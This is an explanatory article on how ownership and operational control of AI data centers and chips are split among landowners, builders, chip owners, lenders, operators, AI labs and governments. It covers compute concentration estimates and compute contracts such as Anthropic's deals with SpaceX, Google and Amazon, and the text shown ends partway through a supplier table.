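# Who Owns and Who Controls AI Data Centers and Chips

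## What is the difference between owning and controlling an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The processing capacity of those chips is called AI compute. The land, the building and the chips are separate pieces of property, and contracts divide their use further. A company named in the news as a site's builder may therefore own only part of it, or none. The nominal owner of an asset is the person or company that holds legal title to it. Operational control is the practical ability to decide what runs on the chips, to stop it, or to give the capacity to someone else.

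Ownership and control are separate at Abilene, Texas, the first campus of Stargate, a data center programme led by OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and the software and cloud company Oracle. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large sites, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Neither company owns the buildings. The campus has an estimated computing capacity equal to that of about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100-equivalents, or H100e), and its computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts.

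### The layers of a facility

The land and the power connection are the bottom layer. They usually belong to a land or energy developer, while a local utility supplies the electricity. At Abilene, the developer is Lancium. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, describes its job as only finding the land and providing the power infrastructure. The companies that put up the buildings lease the site from Lancium under a ground lease, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*.

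The building's owner is typically a data center developer, a specialised landlord or a joint venture with an investment fund. Crusoe (2024), the developer at Abilene, announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings there, with funds from the asset manager Blue Owl and from Primary Digital Infrastructure as sponsors. Some landlords deliver a powered shell, a building with a power connection in which the tenant installs its own computing equipment. Others offer colocation, renting out space, power and cooling for a customer's servers.

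The building can cost less than the equipment inside it. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a forecast by the property firm JLL of about $1.2 trillion in new data center property value between 2026 and 2030. Tenants could spend another $1 trillion to $2 trillion on the equipment.

The chips and the servers that hold them often belong to a hyperscaler, one of the largest data center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in many counts, Oracle). The equipment may also belong to a neocloud, a newer and smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, or to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to hold particular assets and the debt used to pay for them.

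The operator is the company that runs the servers and administers access to them. Its staff replace failed parts, issue login credentials and assign machines to customers. The operator often owns the chips too, but not always. Microsoft, for example, gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's guide to its chip ownership estimates. The word "operate" can be confusing because it also applies to buildings. Crusoe operates a building at Abilene, which means it manages the power, cooling and physical access, but this does not necessarily mean it administers the servers.

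The word "tenant" is just as ambiguous, since a company can rent a building, a set of servers or only computing time. According to press reports collected in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Oracle has a 15-year lease on the Abilene site and rents computing power to OpenAI, so the two companies are tenants in different senses.

The top layer is the AI model, which usually belongs to a frontier lab, a company or division that develops the most capable models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own their models but not the vast majority of the compute they use to train and run them. Google, by contrast, owns chips and a lab, Google DeepMind, and splits its compute between that lab, its other products and outside cloud customers.

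### What each legal relationship gives its holder

Title is legal ownership. Its holder may use an asset, sell it, pledge it to a lender or keep others from using it, except where it has signed those rights away, as owners in this industry usually have. A company that has committed its chips to a customer for five years still owns them, but it cannot use them for its own work during that time without breaking the contract.

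A lease gives the tenant possession of land, a building or machines for a fixed term in return for rent. As long as the tenant keeps to the lease, the landlord cannot lawfully move another company in.

A cloud service contract gives the customer less than that, because the provider keeps possession of the machines. Under the US government's standard definition (Mell and Grance, 2011, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*), a customer that rents basic infrastructure controls the operating systems, storage and applications, but not the underlying hardware. Exclusive use does not by itself give the customer that control, since a third party may own and run a "private cloud" that serves a single organisation. If the provider cuts off the service, the customer may have a good claim for breach of contract, but it has no machines on which to continue its work.

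A secured loan gives the lender a claim on specific property, the collateral, if the borrower defaults. Before a default, the lender's influence comes mostly from conditions in the loan agreement. After a default, the New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, a section of the state's commercial code, allows the lender to take the collateral or make equipment unusable where it stands. The lender may do either without going to court, provided it does not breach the peace.

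An equity stake in a company gives an investor a claim on profits, usually votes, and sometimes a board seat. It does not give the investor a share in the company's machines, so any influence over the chips has to go through the company's management. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in March 2026, yet the two companies were increasingly developing AI separately, on the same tract of land in Abilene.

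A government does not need a contract with the owner to exercise regulatory power. It may forbid a transaction, demand a licence or, under some statutes, direct how companies use their property. The US Defense Production Act, in govinfo's *Priority in contracts and orders*, authorises the president to put defense orders ahead of a company's other business. It also authorises the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which is the basis for an allocation order. These powers expire unless Congress renews them.

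### The three abilities

Deciding what runs means choosing which model to train, or which model to serve to which users. In a rented data center, the customer with the login credentials normally makes this choice. Stopping a job means closing an account, cutting the power or removing the machines. Giving the capacity to someone else is harder than either, because the new user needs working chips, a powered building, people who can run the system, and some assurance that the old user has no better claim.

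Far more parties can stop a computing job in a data center than can choose which job runs. A utility could cut power to a campus, for example, but it cannot train a model there. Even the operator may know little about the job it is stopping. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating AI, partly because these companies can restrict a customer's access. A provider can tell from billing records and basic hardware data how much compute a job has used, and probably whether it is a large training run. It cannot tell what data the customer is training on without access to the customer's code and data.

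*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes operational control as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate those decisions and act. In a leased data center, there may be no single party with all of these abilities, so it is more useful to ask which ones each company holds, and under what conditions.

### An invented facility with six parties

Suppose a data center is about the size of one Abilene building, with some 100 megawatts of power and 127,000 H100e of computing capacity. A landowner rents the site and its power connection to a building company for 50 years. The building company built a powered shell and leases it to an operator for 15 years. A chip company, which is an SPV, owns the servers and leases them to the same operator for five years. A bank lent the chip company most of the purchase price, with the servers as collateral. The operator, a neocloud,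 sells all the capacity to an AI lab for five years under a take-or-pay contract, so the lab pays whether or not it uses the servers.

| Party | Decide what runs | Stop it | Give the capacity to someone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landowner | No | By cutting the power, normally in breach of its lease | The site only, once the ground lease ends |
| Building company | No | By closing the building, normally in breach of its lease | Space and power only, once the operator's lease ends |
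| Chip company | No | By recovering the servers if the operator defaults | The servers only, once the server lease ends |
| Bank | No | After a default on the loan | The servers only, after a default |
| Operator | Technically yes, but it has sold this right to the lab | Yes, within minutes | Technically yes; lawfully only when the lab's contract ends or permits it |
| AI lab | Yes | Yes, its own jobs | Only if its contract allows resale |

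In normal operation, the lab controls the data center, though it owns only its model and data there. The chip company owns the chips, which are probably the most valuable property on the site, but its role is to collect rent and repay the bank.

A contract dispute shifts the advantage to the operator. Suppose the lab complains of poor reliability and withholds payment, and the operator suspends its accounts. A court may later award the lab damages or even order the service restored, but the training run has stopped in the meantime. The operator also loses money, because it still owes rent on the building and the servers while the machines earn nothing. The outcome depends largely on which of them can afford to wait longer.

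What happens after a default depends on who defaulted. If the lab stops paying for good, the operator can end the contract and sell the capacity to another customer. Until it finds one, the operator holds all three abilities itself. If the chip company fails to repay the bank, the bank gains rights over the servers, but it has no lease on the building that houses them, and an operator that has paid its rent is using them. Whether the bank must respect the server lease depends on the terms the parties agreed beforehand. Creditors prefer repossession to a lawsuit because suing takes time and money, according to LibreTexts' *Rights of Creditor on Default and Disposition after Repossession*. With a working cluster, however, the bank may do better to leave the servers in place and collect the operator's rent directly, in which case the lab might not notice any change.

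An operator's failure is more complicated because the building company can recover only the building and the chip company only its servers. Neither can supply compute alone, and bankruptcy proceedings may prevent both from acting. Someone also has to keep the machines working. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) writes that lenders to Elon Musk's company xAI may take over its Colossus cluster after a default and rent it to other AI companies, a form of step-in right. McNulty doubts that they would want to, since modern data center chips fail at roughly 9% a year and a cluster's value depends on the staff who know it.

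Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* describes two earlier failures in which money to pay such staff mattered. Cyxtera, a US data center company, kept running through its 2023 bankruptcy after lenders committed up to $200 million, subject to court approval. When the British provider UKCloud went into liquidation in 2022, the government provided £20 million of working capital so that services could continue while public bodies moved elsewhere.

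Under a valid government order, the government prevails over all six parties. An allocation order would most usefully go to the operator, the company able to carry it out, and the lab would have to make room whatever its contract promised. (How far US emergency law reaches private AI compute is a question of its own.)

A government can also get a tenant removed from a data center through its landlord, without ordering an eviction. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud, on its Entity List, which bars companies from buying AI chips and other advanced American technology without a US licence. Megaspeed's unit Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia from the data center company DayOne, which then told its lenders that it was cutting ties, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not immediately verify (Reuters, *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed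 after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) says that DayOne had 90 days to finish and that it also had a commercial motive, because it needed to remove every link to Megaspeed to win over investors in a planned share offering. Malaysia also advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted firms, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

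DayOne could stop Speedmatrix, but it could never choose what ran on the chips. When such a tenancy ends, the landlord also doesn't get a working cluster. It gets back the space and the power, but ownership of the servers doesn't change.

### Why a count by title can mislead

A party that can deny compute to a lab, agency or country has leverage over what they can build, and a party that can redirect that compute can use it to build something itself. Counts of AI compute usually follow ownership. Epoch AI, for example, aims to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, but it credits rented capacity to the cloud company that provides it. It would therefore credit all of Abilene to Oracle and none to OpenAI. This understates OpenAI's day-to-day control and overstates Oracle's freedom to use the capacity, which Oracle has already committed to a customer. The count also leaves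 out the landlord, the lenders and the government.

A government can misjudge its own position in the same way. It may pay for data centers on its soil to depend less on foreigners, then find that a foreign company runs them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found that US companies operated 48% by value of the projects outside the United States in their dataset, which gives the US government a legal claim over companies running machines in other countries. The estimate is rough because data collection ended in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value. They also caution that whether a legal claim over an operator gives a government control of its machines depends on whether the government can enforce the claim, whether the company cooperates and what international agreements allow.

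## How concentrated is AI compute under different ways of counting?

Analysts can count an AI chip by the company that owns it, the lab that uses it or the country where it is located, and the choice changes how concentrated AI compute appears. At the end of 2025, five companies owned about 71% of AI compute. The five AI labs with the most compute used between 38% and 51%, depending on how many of the world's chips were running by then, and no single lab used more than about 15%.

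### By owner

Epoch AI's 71% figure is the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total.

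There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold since 2022, mostly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI chips, are harder to divide because the company doesn't publish what each customer buys. It does report that its largest customers as a group account for roughly half of its data center revenue, and Epoch splits that revenue between them using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. For 2025, this gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. Epoch then raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by a few percent because they probably pay less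 per chip than other buyers.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on a chip's specification sheet by the figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion leaves out differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, where raw computing speed is usually the bottleneck.

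Sales volumes and customers' shares are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws plausible values for each. It reports the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range. The range can only cover errors that Epoch thought to model, and some revisions have been large. In March 2026, Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes.

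Epoch uses "ownership" loosely. It credits rented compute to the cloud company, and all of xAI's Colossus 2 data center to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. The count is therefore a reasonable guide to which companies can give capacity to someone else once their current contracts end.

Other Epoch AI pages give the hyperscalers' share as 60% or two-thirds. The 60% in Epoch's description of its methods covers only Nvidia chips, so it leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The two-thirds is an earlier estimate of the five companies' share of all AI compute. It appeared in the newsletter announcing the dataset, which said the share had risen from about 60% at the start of 2024. On 15 April 2026 Epoch corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips, which it had included under both Oracle and "Other", inflating the world total by about 1 million H100e. This correction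 probably accounts for the difference between two-thirds and 71%, since the five companies' 14.2 million H100e would be 68% of 21 million but 71% of 20 million. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* still has the old headline, "over two-thirds", beside the 71%, and the two are consistent.

### By user

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs had in December 2025 for research, training and serving users. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

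| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A lab "uses" compute here if it has the capacity available, even if some of the chips sit idle at times. The count does not yet include Chinese labs because the research is still in progress, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI's researchers believe that these five labs had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026.

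The evidence behind the five figures varies widely in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100e.

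Anthropic has made no such disclosure. Epoch starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. That would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips, a burst of growth late in the year, or a mistake in the memo could explain the mismatch.

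For the labs inside Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent company divides its chips. It estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and was operating 3.42 million of them. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes DeepMind's models use 57% of the non-cloud half and 35% of the cloud half, since business customers use Gemini through Google's cloud. That comes to 46% of Google's operating chips, or about 1.58 million H100e. The range around this estimate is wide enough that DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

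A lab's total also depends on whether it includes the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to the lab's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and sells access to them. Epoch leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, and including it might add as much as 25%. Anthropic's cloud partners have a similar arrangement, but Epoch counts that compute, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it and books the revenue. In both cases the lab may be unable to move the machines to its own research, so this capacity arguably belongs with the cloud company if compute is counted by who decides what runs on it.

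### Moving rented chips from owner to user

The two counts are not directly comparable, because the owner count covers chips sold and the user count covers chips in operation. New chips spend weeks or months in assembly, shipping and installation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of those were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is less than 9% of the world total sold, but 11% of the total in operation under the first estimate and 15% under the second.

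The calculation below assumes that hyperscalers install chips about as fast as other owners, and so also own 71% of the chips in operation. It then moves all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use from the hyperscalers' share to the labs' share.

| Party | By owner, 16M operating | By user, 16M operating | By owner, 12M operating | By user, 12M operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five hyperscalers | 11.4M (71%) | 8.4M (53%) | 8.5M (71%) | 5.6M (47%) |
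| OpenAI | About 0 | 1.7M (11%) | About 0 | 1.7M (15%) |
| Anthropic | About 0 | 1.2M (7%) | About 0 | 1.2M (10%) |
| Everyone else | 4.6M (29%) | 4.6M (29%) | 3.5M (29%) | 3.5M (29%) |

The hyperscalers' share falls from 71% to 53% with the larger world total, or to 47% with the smaller one. The true share is probably between 47% and 53%. The two world totals correspond to 80% and 60% of all chips sold, and Epoch's median estimates of the share of chips in operation fall between those figures, at 69% for Google and 74% for Meta.

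The table somewhat exaggerates the fall, because OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, which is not one of the five hyperscalers. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation. Even if all of it had served OpenAI, which it certainly did not, the hyperscalers would have kept 58% of the 16 million. The uncertainty in the labs' compute matters about as much. The hyperscalers' share is 58% if both labs are at the bottom of their ranges and 47% if both are at the top.

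The hyperscalers also don't use all of that 53% themselves, since they rent chips to many customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Reassigning all rented compute from owners to users would require an estimate for each of those customers, and some chips would have to be traced through more than one rental. For example, one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Where Microsoft rents that compute to its own customers, CoreWeave owns the chips, Microsoft sells access to them, and a third company decides what runs on them.

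The ranking of users also depends on whether one counts labs or whole companies. Google DeepMind has less compute than OpenAI by the median estimates. But Google also uses AI chips for search, advertising and other products, and on Epoch's assumptions the whole company was using about 2.3 million H100e. Meta was using about 1.8 million, much of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. So Google was probably using more than OpenAI, and Meta about as much as OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon might rank high too, but Epoch has no estimate of their internal use.

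The five labs in Epoch's user count together had 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the larger world total and 51% of the smaller one. Epoch concluded that the labs probably had less than half. That seems right, though their share would have been slightly over half if installation was slow enough.

Both datasets are almost a year old, which is a long time in a market where the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Neither has a newer edition. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of the group's releases, includes updates to its sales and import data from November 2026 but no later count by owner or user. Some capacity has also changed users but not owners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Google signed a deal to rent another 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October. A count by owner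 would still list all of these chips under SpaceX, but a count by user would no longer list them under SpaceXAI.

### Will two labs control most compute by the end of 2028?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the market. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the two labs will control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028. He estimates that each lab will finish 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts, up from about 2 gigawatts or less at the start of the year. By his estimate, they are taking about 30% of the compute that comes online in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% of what comes online in 2027. Newer chips also do several times more work per watt, so a large share of recent chips provides more computing power than the same share of older ones.

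These numbers don't quite produce a majority. A buyer whose share of new chips rises to half and stays there will approach half of the total stock but never pass it, however good the new chips are, unless it also gets better chips than other buyers in the same year. The forecast therefore depends on how much the labs get in 2028. Patel discusses a scenario in which the two labs take 70% to 80% of that year's new capacity and together reach 100 gigawatts, which he calls a very aggressive goal. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get there, compared with $10 million to $15 million now. It is also unclear whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell so much. And if regulation or safety concerns kept the labs from releasing their best models, they would earn less from each megawatt and could not outbid other buyers so easily.

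Epoch's May 2026 analysis points in the same direction, but more tentatively. In a deliberately naive illustration, the two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Applying the same growth rates to the unrounded shares calculated above (about 18% or 24% at the end of 2025) gives 43% or 58% at the end of 2028. A majority by then is plausible, but it depends as much on how many chips were running in 2025 as on what the labs do next.

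Epoch is more cautious about whether the growth can last. Long-term contracts already commit much of the world's capacity to other customers. Once the labs have taken what capacity they can get, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips, and annual spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch estimates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that point, this spending would have to more than double every year.

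"Control" in this forecast mostly means deciding what runs on the chips. SpaceX and others would own much of the capacity and lease it to the labs, so even if Patel is right, the hyperscalers could still rank first by ownership. That may change, since OpenAI is developing its own chips and Anthropic is buying TPUs from Google.

### By country

AI compute can be counted by country according to where the chips are, the nationality of their owner, or the nationality of the company that runs them. Epoch's import data, built from customs records and estimates of domestic production, indicate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American figure nearly matches the hyperscalers' 71% by coincidence. It includes all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, while the hyperscalers' figure includes their chips in other countries.

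China's share of AI compute is 10% by location and 5% by ownership. Smuggling may account for part of the gap, because the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The ownership figure also excludes any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a count by user would include.

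Richardson and colleagues studied the nationality of operators and found, as noted earlier, that American companies run 48% of non-US projects by value. They searched 193 countries for projects, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and found 775 in 123 of them. These include both existing and planned facilities and have a combined value of $360 billion. Published chip counts were rare, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

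Weighting projects by value greatly increases the American share, because American companies operated only 18% of the projects but tended to operate the expensive ones. Among projects with reported AI applications, they operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Domestic companies operated projects worth 11% of the total value, and Chinese companies 5%, although the researchers think they missed many Chinese projects. Excluding the 36% of value with no known operator raises the American share to about 75%.

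The study's definition of an operator is also broader than the one used here. It covers any company that runs a data center or provides cloud services there. The study's starting list includes Equinix, which mainly rents colocation space to customers and so usually can't choose what runs on their servers.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the other 46% gives 76% of global capacity over which the US government might claim some legal authority. Using Epoch's 72% instead of 54% would raise the total to about 85%, or 81% if no chips in China have an American operator. These sums are imprecise because they combine AI chips with general data center capacity, and also combine projects from different years.

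Different governments can have power over the same servers because of where the servers are, who owns them, and who operates them. Suppose a Japanese company owns servers in Malaysia and hires an American cloud company to run them. Malaysia could shut the site down. The United States could put pressure on the cloud company, which can stop jobs or reassign the machines. Japan could put pressure on the owner to replace the cloud company. A table that counts compute by location, owner, or operator would list all of the servers under only one of these countries.

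### Investors, lenders and government claims

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count based on the claims of investors, lenders or governments, and the existing datasets can't easily be converted into one. Epoch does not separate joint ventures and special purpose vehicles or record which chips are collateral for loans, and it advises against using its figures to value companies' assets.

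It would also be hard to make the shares in such a count add up to 100%. A chip has one title and usually one main user at a time, but several investors, lenders and governments can have claims on it at once. The invented facility in the previous section had 127,000 H100e and six parties with some power over it. Crediting each party with the full capacity would give a total of 762,000 H100e. Most of these powers are also conditional. The bank's share would be zero until the borrower defaulted and perhaps 100% afterwards.

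Counting compute by investor would require tracing the ownership of each company or investment vehicle that owns chips, through holding companies and funds, to the beneficial owners. It would also require data on each investor's voting rights, board seats and vetoes, since a 10% stake with a veto over selling the chips may matter more than a 30% stake without one. Public companies disclose some of this, but private companies and their investment vehicles often don't.

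Counting AI compute by lender would start with individual loan agreements. For each loan, it would require the number and type of chips pledged, their location, the amount still owed, the order in which creditors get paid, and the events that count as a default. It would also require knowing whether the lender could take over the customer contracts and the building lease.

Government claims would take the most work to count. A researcher would have to match each site's location, owner, operator and users to the laws that apply to them, and record what each law permits, because a power to demand information is very different from a power to reassign the machines. Epoch's data on chip locations and the list of operators from Richardson and colleagues are a possible starting point, but neither links individual chips to both an owner and an operator.

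## What do compute contracts give AI labs, and what do cloud providers keep?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together decided what ran on computing capacity equivalent to about 2.9 million H100 chips. Other companies owned almost all of that capacity, and the labs' control over its use lasts only as long as their contracts. The contracts also limit when a provider may lawfully stop a lab's work or rent the capacity to another customer. In return, the lab commits in advance to pay the provider.

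### The clauses that divide control

A reserved-capacity clause requires the provider to set aside a certain amount of compute for the lab from an agreed date. The lab decides what runs on it, and the provider can't rent it to anyone else. In return, the provider usually wants a take-or-pay clause, which makes the lab pay for the compute even if it sits idle. Anthropic has one with Google. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL, quotes the company's draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A separate resale clause determines whether the lab may rent its idle chips to another company.

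Under an exclusivity clause, a lab may promise to buy compute from only one cloud provider, or a provider may promise a whole site to one lab. Under a right of first refusal, which is weaker, the lab may seek offers elsewhere, but its existing provider can keep the business by matching them. The provider benefits even if it never uses this right, because it learns about the lab's plans early and rivals have less reason to prepare offers that it can match.

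An acceptable-use clause lists what the customer may not do with the machines, such as breaking the law or attacking other computers. It matters most when paired with a suspension clause, which lets the provider stop a customer's access for a breach, an unpaid bill or a security threat. The provider's power depends largely on who decides that a breach has happened and whether the customer gets time to fix it. If the provider can decide alone and act at once, the lab can only dispute the decision afterwards, while its models are offline.

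Termination ends the contract permanently. Some contracts allow it only for cause, typically a serious breach that the other side has failed to fix after a warning. Others allow it for convenience, so a party can leave without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. The difference matters a great deal to a lab, because a provider that can terminate for convenience can take back its chips without proving anything about the lab's conduct.

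Contracts may also specify which customers get capacity first if the provider has less than it promised. Without such a clause, the provider chooses, and customers who lose out can only claim compensation. This is awkward for Anthropic because its three main cloud suppliers also develop AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

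Finally, an assignment clause governs whether a party may transfer the contract to another company. It may not help a lab whose provider gets a new owner. If SpaceX bought a neocloud that served Anthropic, the neocloud would normally remain the party to the contract, so the contract would not have been transferred. Anthropic would need a separate change-of-control clause to leave. A provider might want the same protection in case a rival buys the lab.

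### Anthropic and SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic was short of compute and SpaceX had too much. Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. When SpaceX acquired xAI, it also got Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had never attracted enough users to use its full capacity. Axios cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though low demand may explain only part of that.

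Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 and later part of Colossus 2. SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in its S-1, the registration statement companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was still arriving. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) comes from these terms. The agreements "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice", according to the filing as quoted in Willison (2026).

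About a week later, Elon Musk gave a different account on X. He described a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that he had warned Anthropic that SpaceX might want the capacity back if compute became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that SpaceX's filing had not mentioned a 180-day term.

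The final prospectus, which SpaceX published on 12 June, mostly reconciles the two accounts. Under the terms it describes, either party could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the earliest the deal could end. If he meant that neither party could give notice until day 180, the deal could not have ended until about nine months after it started.

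The table compares the headline value with what Anthropic would have owed after giving notice at the first opportunity. All the amounts are upper limits because they don't reflect the reduced fee in the first two months.

| Terms | Earliest end | Most that Anthropic would owe | Share of $45 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-1 of 20 May: 90 days' notice at any time | 3 months | $3.75 billion | 8% |
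| Prospectus of 12 June: notice after three months | 6 months | $7.5 billion | 17% |
| Musk's account, if notice had to wait until day 180 | 9 months | $11.25 billion | 25% |
| Full term to May 2029 | 36 months | $45 billion | 100% |

Under the terms in the final prospectus, Anthropic had firmly committed to pay at most a sixth of the headline value, and SpaceX to provide only six months of compute. Either company could leave at little cost, so neither could count on the deal continuing.

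Anthropic and SpaceX kept the deal and enlarged it. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. The monthly bill should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The deal now consists of two agreements. Neither party can cancel them during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027, but after that either party can end them on 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) therefore describes the $120.5 billion as a ceiling.

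Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one agreement could end in early April 2027 at the earliest, and the other at the end of May. The companies have not published how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements. If almost all of it falls under the one that can end in April, Anthropic would owe about $12.4 billion for the four months from December until its exit, at the full rate. If almost all of it falls under the other, Anthropic would owe about $18.6 billion. These amounts are 10% to 15% of the ceiling and exclude what Anthropic paid before December.

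Musk has also claimed on X that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the companies' formal announcement did not include this right and that the contract may not either. Outsiders cannot check because SpaceX has not made the agreements public. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that it did not have to file them because its business did not substantially depend on them.

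If the "reclaim" right exists, its strength would depend on who decides what counts as harm. If SpaceX decides, Musk could stop a competitor's work on his own judgment. Even without the right, SpaceX will soon be able to give 90 days' notice to end either agreement without a reason, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. The right would therefore matter most before those dates, or in a dispute where SpaceX did not want to wait 90 days.

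### Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October and an amendment a week later, Anthropic disclosed much firmer commitments to the large cloud companies, which also own shares in it. The amendment raised its minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The other terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

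| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to repair it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to repair it |
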